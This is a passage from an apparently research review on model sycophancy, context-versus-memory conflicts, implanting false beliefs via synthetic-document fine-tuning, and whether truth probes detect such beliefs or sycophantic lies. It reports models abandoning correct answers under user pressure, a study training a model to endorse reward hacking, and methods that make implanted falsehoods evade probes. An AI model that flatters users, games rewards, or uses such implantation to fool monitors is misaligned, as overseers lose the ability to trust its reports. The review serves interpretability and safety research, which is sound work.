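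Ablating a head is cruder than patching it, because it also removes whatever else the head does. But ablating one opinion head in Llama raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect is spread across more heads, and the best single ablation raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by 16 and 18 points, respectively.

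Most of the same heads mattered when the form of the opinion changed. Eight of Llama's top ten also ranked in the top ten for free-form trivia questions, for opinions that came after the model had already answered correctly, and for opinions that described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. The heads can't be copying a word in that last case, because the opinion and the option share no content words.

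The opinion heads don't seem to carry the answer itself either. The researchers moved head outputs between prompts with unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Outputs from the late heads made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely in the second prompt. Outputs from the opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. An opinion head may carry something closer to "the answer the user named", which later layers have to look up in the prompt.

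Seven of the top ten opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base version of Llama. Post-training, which turned the base model into an assistant, raised the average effect of the strongest opinion heads from 0.051 to 0.116 and left the late heads almost unchanged.

### What happens to the right answer

The results for stated opinions suggest that an opinion in the prompt redirects the model's retrieval before it settles on the right answer. Probes on the late heads read the correct answer in the plain run, but the wrong one when the prompt included an opinion. On average, the logit lens found no stage at which the right answer took the lead and then lost it. These results don't fit the description "the model knows but does not say", which suggests that the model works out the right answer and then withholds it.

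Llama clearly has the knowledge, since removing the opinion's influence restores the right answer. But it may never retrieve that answer in the conversation where it agrees with the user. The researchers looked for answers at the last token and did not test a truth direction, so the activations could still indicate elsewhere that the opinion is false.

"Are you sure?" works differently because the user doesn't propose another answer. Llama gave up 38.6% of its correct answers after this kind of challenge, Mistral 10.7% and Gemma 0.8%. Only four of Llama's top ten heads were also in the top ten for a stated opinion. Several of the other six carried the correct answer after the challenge, and replacing their outputs with those from before the challenge helped restore that answer. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer.

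This looks more like the model knowing the correct answer but not saying it. However, the model's first answer is already in the conversation by then, and every first answer in this experiment was correct, so the heads may carry information about what the model said before instead of what is true. Challenging the model on questions it first got wrong would separate these two possibilities.

### Can a truth score predict agreement?

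If a model agrees with users mainly when its knowledge of the truth is weak, a truth score taken beforehand should predict when it will agree. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) tested this in *The Hypocrisy Gap* with three open models and a standard set of sycophancy questions.

Each model first judged whether a proposed answer was correct, with no user opinion in the prompt. A sparse logistic probe was trained on SAE features of the activation at the last prompt token to separate true from false answers. The probe's score for the true answer is $T$. In a second conversation, a user proposed the wrong answer, and the model had to explain its view in a few sentences and end with a verdict on whether the user was right. Applying the same probe to the SAE features averaged over this reply gives a second score, $F$. After standardising both scores, the "hypocrisy gap" is $H = T - F$. The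 table shows the AUROC of each score for detecting agreement with the user.

| Model | Truth score beforehand, $T$ | Score of the reply, $F$ | Gap, $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.575 | 0.237 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.534 | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.494 | 0.361 | 0.587 |

The first column tests prediction, and the truth score has almost no predictive power. Shiromani and colleagues give the range as 0.53 to 0.58 for all three models, but Llama's figure is just below 0.5. Values above 0.5 are also the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, because they mean that models agreed slightly more often when their truth score was higher.

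The gap does better, but nearly all of its success comes from $F$. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of 0.237 into 0.763, so the two are equally informative. With its ranking reversed, $F$ scores 0.763, 0.532 and 0.639, higher than the gap in two of the three models. $F$ includes the part of the reply where the model gives its verdict, so it measures agreement that has already happened.

The test leaves room for a better predictor. $T$ measures only how highly the probe scores the right answer. The user's wrong answer might score almost as high, and the margin between the two could matter more. The test also used only one layer per model, and the number of usable replies ranged from 51 to 400. In two other models, fine-tuning the SAE on questions from the same benchmark raised the gap's AUROC to 0.96 and 0.94, but these results are weak evidence of how well the gap would predict on other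 kinds of question.

The patching results may partly explain why the prediction is weak. If an opinion redirects retrieval before it starts, agreement may depend more on how strongly the early heads pick up the opinion than on how firmly the model endorses the truth in a separate conversation. Nobody has tested whether the strength of this signal predicts on which questions a model abandons the true answer.

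### An expert user and a verified source

Language models can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is attributed to a verified source than when it comes from a user who claims expertise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) paired the same wrong answers with two notes, one beginning "According to the verified source" and the other "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". Given the source note, seven of eight models changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had gotten right. The source note had more effect than the expert note in most of them, although OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't give way to either.

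They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each note, from prompts with and without it. Removing a direction from the activations changed how often each model accepted the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
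| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Each direction mainly affects its own kind of note, but their effects overlap. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

The two directions are also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, but directions this close can still act differently. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.95, removing the first leaves a remainder of the second with length $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$, which may be enough to affect the answer. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation, that the shared part encodes that someone has endorsed an answer and the small difference encodes who did.

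A related direction, which they fitted to source notes with both right and wrong answers, gave the largest practical gain. Removing it cut Qwen3.5's acceptance of wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2% on trivia. They did not test whether the model could still learn from a source that was right. The experiments on opinion heads did not test this either, since every opinion in them was wrong.

### A false document against memory

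A context-memory conflict occurs when a document or other text in the prompt (the context) contradicts what the model learned in training (its memory). Which one the model follows depends heavily on the set-up.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models questions such as who directed a film, each preceded by one sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first gave their own answer and then read that a new source disagreed. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models repeated the wrong answer between 6% and 71% of the time.

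The 99% figure may reflect a sensible reading of the task rather than gullibility, because a question placed right after a sentence that answers it looks like a reading exercise. The second condition also changed two things at once, since the models had committed to an answer and the prompt explicitly mentioned a disagreement.

Once the models had given an answer, they were more likely to keep it if the fact was well known. Each time a subject's monthly Wikipedia views rose by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale), the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the best known. This fits the idea that models are less easily swayed on facts they have learned well, although page views are only an indirect measure of a model's knowledge.

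Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this wording, Qwen3-14B favoured the capital it had learned in training in 0% of cases. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, the figure was 95%. Testing only the first wording would suggest that the false statement always overrides what this model learned in training.

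Repeating the false sentence once made every Pythia model choose the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. Changing "is London" to "is not London" made Pythia-12B choose London 42 percentage points less often but hardly affected the smallest Pythia model, so the larger model was at least using the negation.

Models sometimes repeat a false statement from the context only because they have not learned the correct answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without any false statement, the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test.

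### Heads and directions that shift the balance

Earlier work divided attention heads into "context heads", which promote the answer given in the prompt, and "memory heads", which promote the answer learned in training. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong found that these heads can switch roles when the prompt conflicts slightly more or less with the model's knowledge. Switching off a context head may therefore restore the remembered answer for one prompt but not for a slightly different one. The opinion heads look more stable, since eight of the top ten recur across formats. However, those tests varied how the user expressed the opinion and did not systematically vary how strongly it conflicted with the model's knowledge.

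Activation directions offer another way to control the outcome. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, computed one from pairs of sentences that mention the same wrong answer. In one pair, the relevant sentence places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas, and the irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas as a source of seeds. The direction is the average activation for the irrelevant sentences minus the average for the relevant ones.

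Adding 30 times this direction at the tokens of the wrong answer made Gemma 2 2B return to the remembered answer on up to 66% of questions, compared with almost none before. The encoder-decoder model T5Gemma-2B reached 74%, and the smaller OLMo-2-1B only 25%. Subtracting 3 times the direction made Gemma copy an irrelevant wrong answer on up to 34% of questions.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it takes a smaller push, works at more positions in the prompt and does less damage to fluency. At these settings, however, the push towards recall changed a larger share of Gemma's answers. The researchers instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may partly explain why recall was harder to induce.

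The push towards recall worked by shifting the model's attention away from the wrong answer and towards the subject of the question. This made the model ignore the false statement rather than reject it as false.

Farahani and colleagues describe two related results from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found SAE features that correlate with relying on the context or on memory, and could push a model towards either source by changing them. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to use whichever source the task called for, and found a single direction in one layer that continuously adjusts how much the model relies on each. Shifting a model towards memory in this way would protect it from a false document but also stop it from learning from a true one.

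### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons, which are units inside the MLPs of the last layers, change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words but hardly change the order of those words. Their output lies mostly in directions that have little effect when the model converts its final activation into word scores. But the model rescales that activation first, so a large addition in one of these directions shrinks the rest of the activation, and therefore the scores. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, their relative probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes these to 73% and 27%, so the first word is still more likely.

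Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested an earlier suggestion that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the context. They gave models prompts like "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and held each entropy neuron at its average activity. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, continued with "English" when the neurons were intact, but with "Japanese" when 12 of them were held at their averages.

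Such switches were rare. Fixing the entropy neurons turned only 0.4% of Phi-1.5's remembered answers into copied ones, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the replies that matched neither memory nor the context, 2.5% became copied answers, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. By total number of changes, the entropy neurons ranked in the top 1% compared with random sets for Phi-1.5, but only around the top 8% or 9% for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B.

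The neurons cannot explain much of the competition between a stated falsehood and the model's own knowledge, because intervening on them leaves 99.5% of remembered answers in place. Tighidet and colleagues call the neurons' role significant, which is fair as a statistical statement about some of the models. The small effect makes sense because these neurons barely change how the model ranks possible next words. They are most likely to change the answer when two answers are nearly tied.

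### Better judgement or more reluctance?

Most of these experiments count only how often a model accepts a falsehood. That count can't distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to agree. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates the two.

It needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of cases in which the model gives in when the user is right, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share in which it gives in when the user is wrong. Then

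$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Discrimination, $d'$, is zero for a model that gives in equally often in both cases. Bias, $c$, is positive for a reluctant model and negative for one that gives in easily. A model that accepts 84% of right corrections and 50% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 1 and a $c$ of −0.5. One that accepts 50% and 16% also has a $d'$ of 1, but its $c$ is +0.5. The second model gives in to far fewer falsehoods and is no better at recognising them.

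Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this to seven models. They chose questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook.

When the user claimed expertise, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna accepted 60.8% of right corrections and 6.7% of wrong ones. Since $z(0.608) \approx 0.27$ and $z(0.067) \approx -1.50$, $d'$ is about 1.77 and $c$ about 0.61. The published values, 1.75 and 0.60, include a small adjustment for extreme rates. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro had the best discrimination, with $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8 across the four kinds of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether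 or not the user was right, which is too close to 100% for a reliable estimate.

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek gave in to 97% of wrong answers backed by invented textbooks and 93% of right answers backed by real ones. More forceful wording had little additional effect.

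Basta and colleagues then tried two instructions on three of the models. One was a general warning not to simply agree with the user. The other, longer instruction told the model to treat claims of expertise as a reason to check its answer again, and to change the answer only if an argument or piece of evidence held up. These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

| Model | Instruction | Gave in, user wrong | Gave in, user right | $d'$ | $c$ |
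|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| | Warning | 4.0% | 48.6% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| | Evidence rule | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| | Warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| | Evidence rule | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| | Warning | 65.3% | 84.6% | 0.62 | −0.70 |
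| | Evidence rule | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

Both instructions mainly made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant to accept answers. Under the evidence rule, it accepted almost no wrong answers, but it also accepted only half as many right ones. The same rule made Ministral 3B accept more wrong answers.

Only Llama's discrimination improved under the evidence rule, and the gain over the general warning held up only when the user cited a textbook. Some of that improvement may reflect Llama's starting point, because giving in to almost everything hides any ability to discriminate. The instructions changed how readily models gave in much more than how well they discriminated. Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions had a similar effect.

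Even a high $d'$ doesn't prove that a model recognises a good correction. The two rates come from different questions, and a model may be less sure of its answers to those it got wrong. If so, a model that gives in whenever it is unsure will accept more right corrections than wrong ones without evaluating either. The models' stated confidence didn't help to check this, because it was mostly between 83% and 99% even for wrong answers. Measuring the entropy of each answer before the user objects would show how much of $d'$ comes from doubt alone.

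The same models did far better when the prompt contained something they could check. In a second experiment, they acted as support agents who could change a customer's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Across 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, and they made it for at least 98% of confirmed requests. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five, although it had given up nearly every correct answer when a user objected. Ministral 3B made the change without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed some kind of authority in 45 of those 58.

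## What happens when the false claim comes in training?

Training on a false document changes a model's weights, so the model can learn the falsehood. If the document appears only in the prompt, it competes with what the model has already learned, and its influence ends with the conversation.

Researchers study false claims learned in training with synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF). They pick a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that take it for granted, and train an existing model to predict the text of those documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a description of a world in which the claim was true. A model then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 news articles, textbooks and other documents set in that world, for about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages to make Llama 3.3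 70B less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Training on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents worked about as well when they asked about the claim directly, but much worse when they tested its consequences.

### Documents that warn the reader

Slocum and colleagues also put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. In May 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported the same problem even with much stronger warnings and called it Negation Neglect.

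They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python textbook. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba. They then asked 50 questions of four types, some of them designed to detect a model that only repeats the claim. The belief rate is the share of replies that treat the claim as true.

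| What the model read | Where | Belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 2.5% |
| Documents asserting the claim | Training | 92.4% |
| The same documents, with warnings at the start and end | Training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings that also give the true version of events | Training | 39.9% |
| Documents whose own sentences deny the claim (two claims only) | Training | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings at the start and end | Prompt | 15.3% |

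Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When documents instead described the claim as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, a smaller Qwen model's belief rate still rose from 12% to over 97%. Negation Neglect also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The last row shows that the model can understand the warnings, since it mostly rejects the claim when the labelled documents are in its prompt. It fails after training, when someone asks about Ed Sheeran without the warnings in the prompt and the model has to rely on what it retained.

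A "not" inside the sentence works much better, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". However, this test used new documents that described the claim as a myth throughout, so the position of the "not" was not the only difference. The 7% figure comes from documents about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, which said he was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap, so training had associated his name with dentistry despite the "not".

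### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues propose that models have a bias towards representing such claims as true. To test this, they trained a smaller Qwen model on heavily labelled documents about an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, together with replies to 150 questions that denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to reject the claim, and it predicted the documents as well as a model trained without those replies. Training can therefore produce a model that fits the documents and denies the claim, but belief quickly returned when the researchers continued training on the documents alone.

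This result describes the bias but not its cause. It also relies on the model's replies and prediction error, not its activations. The model may have represented the eruption as false in the first phase, or it may have represented it as true and learned to deny it in conversation. In the second case, the model would have held the belief throughout. A truth probe applied at the end of the first phase could help distinguish these cases.

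A rival explanation is that training data has rarely included documents with such warnings, so models have not learned how to update on them. There is little evidence for this. Mayne and colleagues made a small attempt to teach a model what the labels mean, with mixed or negative results. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes an informal experiment on a single claim. gabeorosan first found that a denial from a credible expert worked better than a bare warning, but later attributed most of the difference to wording and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim.

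Another possibility is that a model stores only what it can't predict from the preceding text. In a short follow-up test, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model then learned to write the same documents without coming to believe the claim at all.

This could also explain a result from Slocum and colleagues. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that a false story was true, and the model did not believe the story once they removed the prompt. They suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary beliefs alone. But the system prompt also contained the story, so the model could have produced the right replies by reading the prompt rather than remembering the story. Neither test measured activations, so both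 explanations remain possible.

### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like real knowledge. They measure it in three ways, which overlap with the standards for belief discussed earlier:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
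- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal similarity** is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

The study compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which changes single facts by editing a model's weights directly. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompt made models use the claim in related tasks, but they often gave it up when challenged. Beliefs implanted by SDF mostly survived being challenged, except for some of the most implausible ones, and longer reasoning hardly weakened them. However, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise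 a text that stated it.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a logistic probe at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether an airline is a company. An implanted claim passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Most SDF claims passed, but so did most claims that came only from the system prompt. Since the prompted models often backed down when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

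In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any general truth direction could still expose the implanted falsehoods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20 false and 20 true facts at once, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the test set. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 topics, using the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted truths served as a control, because without them the probe could succeed by recognising traces of synthetic text.

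| Kind of false claim | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | The tariffs that Donald Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | Passed | All passed |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Passed | 3 of 5 passed |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly passed | Detected |
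| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weakest results | Detected |

Slocum and colleagues call the claims that passed "linearly indiscriminable" from real knowledge. This is slightly too strong, because the test covers only directions that work across topics, and a direction specific to one claim might still separate it from the truth. The result in the top row is the least surprising, because a model that has learned nothing else about April 2025 has no knowledge for the false claim to contradict.

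A probe's ability to pick out false claims doesn't show that the model disbelieves them, either. The researchers compared a similar probe's direction with an SAE's features and read examples for the 20 that overlapped most. Some were what one would expect of a truth probe, such as a feature that fires on false geography like "The capital of Canada is Toronto". Others fire on impossible hypotheticals, like a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, or on words for what is normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have separated the false claims partly by how the documents presented them. The researchers didn't ablate these features, so their role in the model's answers is unknown.

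A belief can pass the behavioural tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as a useful way to find those flaws. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. They then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat. Learning to cheat can make a model misbehave more widely. A prompt describing the cheating as acceptable prevented this, but training on the documents did not. Models trained on them scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. However, the implanted view is a value judgement that conflicts with an association the model already had, so beliefs about cakes or golfers might behave differently.

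### "Qwen believes it, but it's false"

Training documents can also describe the model's own beliefs. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* used about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen, the model under test, wrongly believes some claim. According to one set, Qwen thinks that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. The experiment then measured separately whether the model said that Qwen holds this belief and whether it gave the wrong metal itself.

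After training, whichever identity the system prompt gave it, the model said that Qwen makes the mistake. But the model itself usually made the mistake more often when the prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. The same weights can evidently hold both the error and the correct answer. On another claim, about whether a different enzyme complex needs lipoic acid, one reply as "Qwen" confidently invented a mechanism to support the error, while a reply as "Claude" gave the textbook answer.

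The effect was moderate for most harmless claims and much smaller for claims that could hurt a user, such as one about when a toxic nickel compound forms. When the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen but did not adopt it itself.

The model called Claude mostly rejected the false claim, although it had also trained on documents about it. Those documents give the correct fact and attribute the mistake to someone, so they are closer to the corrections and in-sentence denials that worked better in the earlier experiment. This may explain the apparent conflict with Negation Neglect.

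The system prompt may also act as an instruction to behave like the Qwen described in the documents. The experiment can't rule this out, and it didn't measure activations. Running a truth probe under both identities would show whether the name changes what the model represents as true or only its output.

### What a truth probe can still detect

A truth probe can flag a falsehood only if the model represents it as false. Before SDF, a good probe scores "Cakes bake at 350°F" higher than "Cakes bake at 450°F". If SDF succeeds, the order reverses, and the probe flags the correct temperature as false. Its AUROC on such pairs is then near 0, even if it still works on other topics. The model's replies can reverse too. In debates run by Slocum and colleagues, SDF models often argued that the true claim was wrong. A signal that perfectly predicted rejection would, in those cases, predict that the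 model rejects a true claim.

Real changes in the score are less tidy. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* applied a difference-of-means probe to Llama-3 8B before and after SDF:

| False claim | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and other wrong instructions | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

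The probe already scored the dwarf planet claim as true before any training, so the third row provides little evidence about implantation. The cake claim ended up with a score near the middle, which does not clearly classify it as true or false.

Training a model on one falsehood may also make a probe worse at telling true from false among unrelated statements. In the same experiment, the average score of plainly true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while the average for false ones stayed below 0.05. The post concludes that true statements became harder to separate from false ones, but with averages this far apart, the probe could still have scored every true statement above every false one. Training on ordinary maths problems had nearly as large an effect.

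In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents featuring invented companies and people. They then tested a probe from the original model on statements about whether other things exist. Its AUROC for separating real from fictional things fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When asked, the trained model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before the training. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The effect on Qwen was also smaller when the researchers trained an earlier version of the model, from before it became an assistant, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model.

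Auditors can look for implanted claims in other ways. The stricter probe detected many of them, but it needed known falsehoods from the same training. Models often mentioned the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, and comparing a model's activations with those of the original model can reveal the topic, but neither method shows that the claim is false. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to name something true that they had recently learned, the models mentioned the implanted topic about as often as when asked for something false.

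Researchers could try to test lie detectors by using SDF to implant a belief in a model and then training the model to deny it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they would first have to confirm that the model holds the belief, using much the same methods as for any other belief.

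## Do the findings hold across models, datasets and methods?

A probe trained on plain facts might not recognise a lie that a model tells to please a user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They started with five kinds:

| Kind of truth | True example |
|---|---|
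| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A witness describes telling the jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the false versions. Some add a "not", while others change a number or swap in wrong information, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting negation alone.

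They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered science questions without context, then saw the same questions with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who named an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its earlier answer for the expert's. In the honest comparison cases, the expert named the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

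For "expectation-inverted" lying, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement follows the instruction and counts as honest, and a true one counts as a lie. A perfect detector of literal truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0 on this set.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data, but they scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. The probe for inverted lies scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

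The researchers chose the layer and type of probe based on how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, which favoured successful transfer among those kinds. Still, a gap between near-perfect and near-chance performance is too large for that choice to explain.

Another possible explanation for the truth probe's failure on sycophantic lies is that the model doesn't represent the expert's answer as false. The model's earlier answer shows what it favoured without the expert's input, but it may favour a different answer once that input is given. The patching experiments on opinion heads suggested that a user's opinion redirects retrieval before the model settles on an answer. The specialised probe's success shows that the two cases differ internally, but the difference could be a conflict between the expert's answer and the model's earlier one.

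### Why a probe trained on everything still works

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. This can happen even when transfer between two datasets fails completely. Imagine activations with only two numbers:

| | Activation | Score of a probe trained on facts, (1, 1) | Score of a probe trained on both, (1, 0) |
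|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Honest reply to a user | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic lie | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The first number separates honesty from falsehood in both datasets, but the second reverses between them, much as the polarity-sensitive direction does between affirmative and negated statements. Training on both datasets stops the probe from using the second number, just as adding negated statements to the training data stops a truth probe from using the polarity-sensitive direction.

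*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar case in a model trained through rewards to deceive. It reports that a probe fitted in one kind of context failed where the model deceived, but one fitted on mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations.

A joint probe can also succeed without finding a general direction, for example by adding together one direction that works only for facts and another that works only for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues looked for both general and specific directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations before training the next. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider-trading cases. After removing the general directions and those shared by some of the datasets, they still found directions that worked in one dataset and were close to chance in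 the others.

They call this range of directions a spectrum, and their erasure experiments also suggest that some directions lie in the middle of it. After the information about one kind of truth was erased, probes for other kinds still classified their own data perfectly, but some of them no longer worked on a third kind.

"General truth direction" is a loose name for what the joint probe found. To handle the inverted lies, the probe has to score true statements high in ordinary prompts and low after the instruction to be dishonest, which a measure of literal truth could not do. At least on that dataset, the direction may more closely track whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for.

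### Comparing two directions

Researchers often compare probes by the ordinary cosine similarity of their directions. Ying and colleagues found this misleading, because it was near zero even for some pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. They instead weighted the comparison by how much the test activations vary in each direction:

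$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the directions are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, which have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) ≈ 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of the weight they give the second number, which hardly varies, so they rank statements in nearly the same order even though their directions look almost opposite.

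The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data and the other gives similar scores, the other should do well too. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so researchers can't use it to predict a failure before they have labels.

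A low ordinary cosine similarity between two truth directions, including in earlier studies, is weak evidence that a model represents two unrelated kinds of truth. A direct transfer test is more informative.

### Steering and the effect of post-training

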